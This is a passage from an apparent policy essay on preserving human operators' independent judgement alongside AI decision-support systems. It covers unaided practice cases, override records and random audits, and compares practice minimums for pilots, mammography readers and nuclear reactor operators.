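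Having operators decide some cases without the system measures whether they can reason independently, not whether they do so when they have its advice. An operator might decide 50 of every 1,000 cases this way, which takes 25 hours at 30 minutes each. If the system is more accurate than the operator, the people in those 50 cases would get worse decisions, so it is fairer to use old cases with known outcomes, or to show the operator the system's advice before the decision takes effect. The organisation should compare the results with a fixed standard as well as with the operator's own earlier results, because a newcomer may never have developed the necessary skills.

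Override records are the easiest evidence to collect and the weakest, but they become more useful if operators note why they rejected a recommendation and which source they used. An operator who never cites anything outside the system's own file probably has no independent source or doesn't use it. The organisation should also pick some approvals at random and investigate them thoroughly. This directly estimates wrong approvals, which the formula is meant to limit, and can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

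### Practice minimums in aviation, medicine and nuclear power

Some professions already have numerical minimums for how much practitioners must use a skill. The US rule for nuclear reactor operators appears in *§ 55.53 Conditions of licenses* of the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations. The table compares it with the US rules for pilots and for physicians who read mammograms.

| | Minimum practice | After a lapse |
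|---|---|---|
| Pilots who carry passengers | Three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days | Make them without passengers |
| Physicians who interpret mammograms | 960 examinations in the past 24 months | Read up to 240 under supervision |
| Operators of power reactors | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter | Work 40 hours under supervision, including a complete tour of the plant |

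The reactor rule was in force in July 2026, but it may change. A Health Physics Society list, *NRC Proposed Rules and HPS Section Assignments* (2026), shows that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission planned to propose amendments in June to several parts of its regulations, including the part on operators' licences.

These rules show that a regulator can set a numerical minimum and enforce it from a logbook. But they measure activity rather than performance, and two of them would do little to preserve independent reasoning alongside AI. The mammography rule does not require physicians to read any of the 960 examinations without software, so a physician who agreed with the software every time would qualify. A reactor operator can meet the minimum with quiet shifts in which the automation does nearly everything, the situation Bainbridge worried about. The pilot rule is stricter because it requires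 the pilot to be the only person handling the controls, and to have landed at night before carrying passengers at night.

A minimum for decision support should likewise count only cases that the operator decided without the system, and those cases should resemble the ones in which the system's errors do the most harm. An agency would need to test how many cases are enough. It could start by guessing 20 a month, then compare staff who do ten with staff who do 30 on the same planted errors. If both groups catch the same number, ten is probably enough.

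A practice minimum works best alongside a test. Reactor operators must also complete a requalification programme that includes a yearly operating test. The logbook is a cheap, continuous record of practice, and the test measures whether the practice is working. A hospital could do the same with a monthly count of unaided readings and a yearly test using planted errors.

The pilot rule also applies only to flights with passengers, so a pilot who has fallen behind can practise alone until the count is back to three. Similarly, an operator who drops below the minimum could work through old cases, or decide new ones under a colleague's supervision, before approving recommendations alone again.
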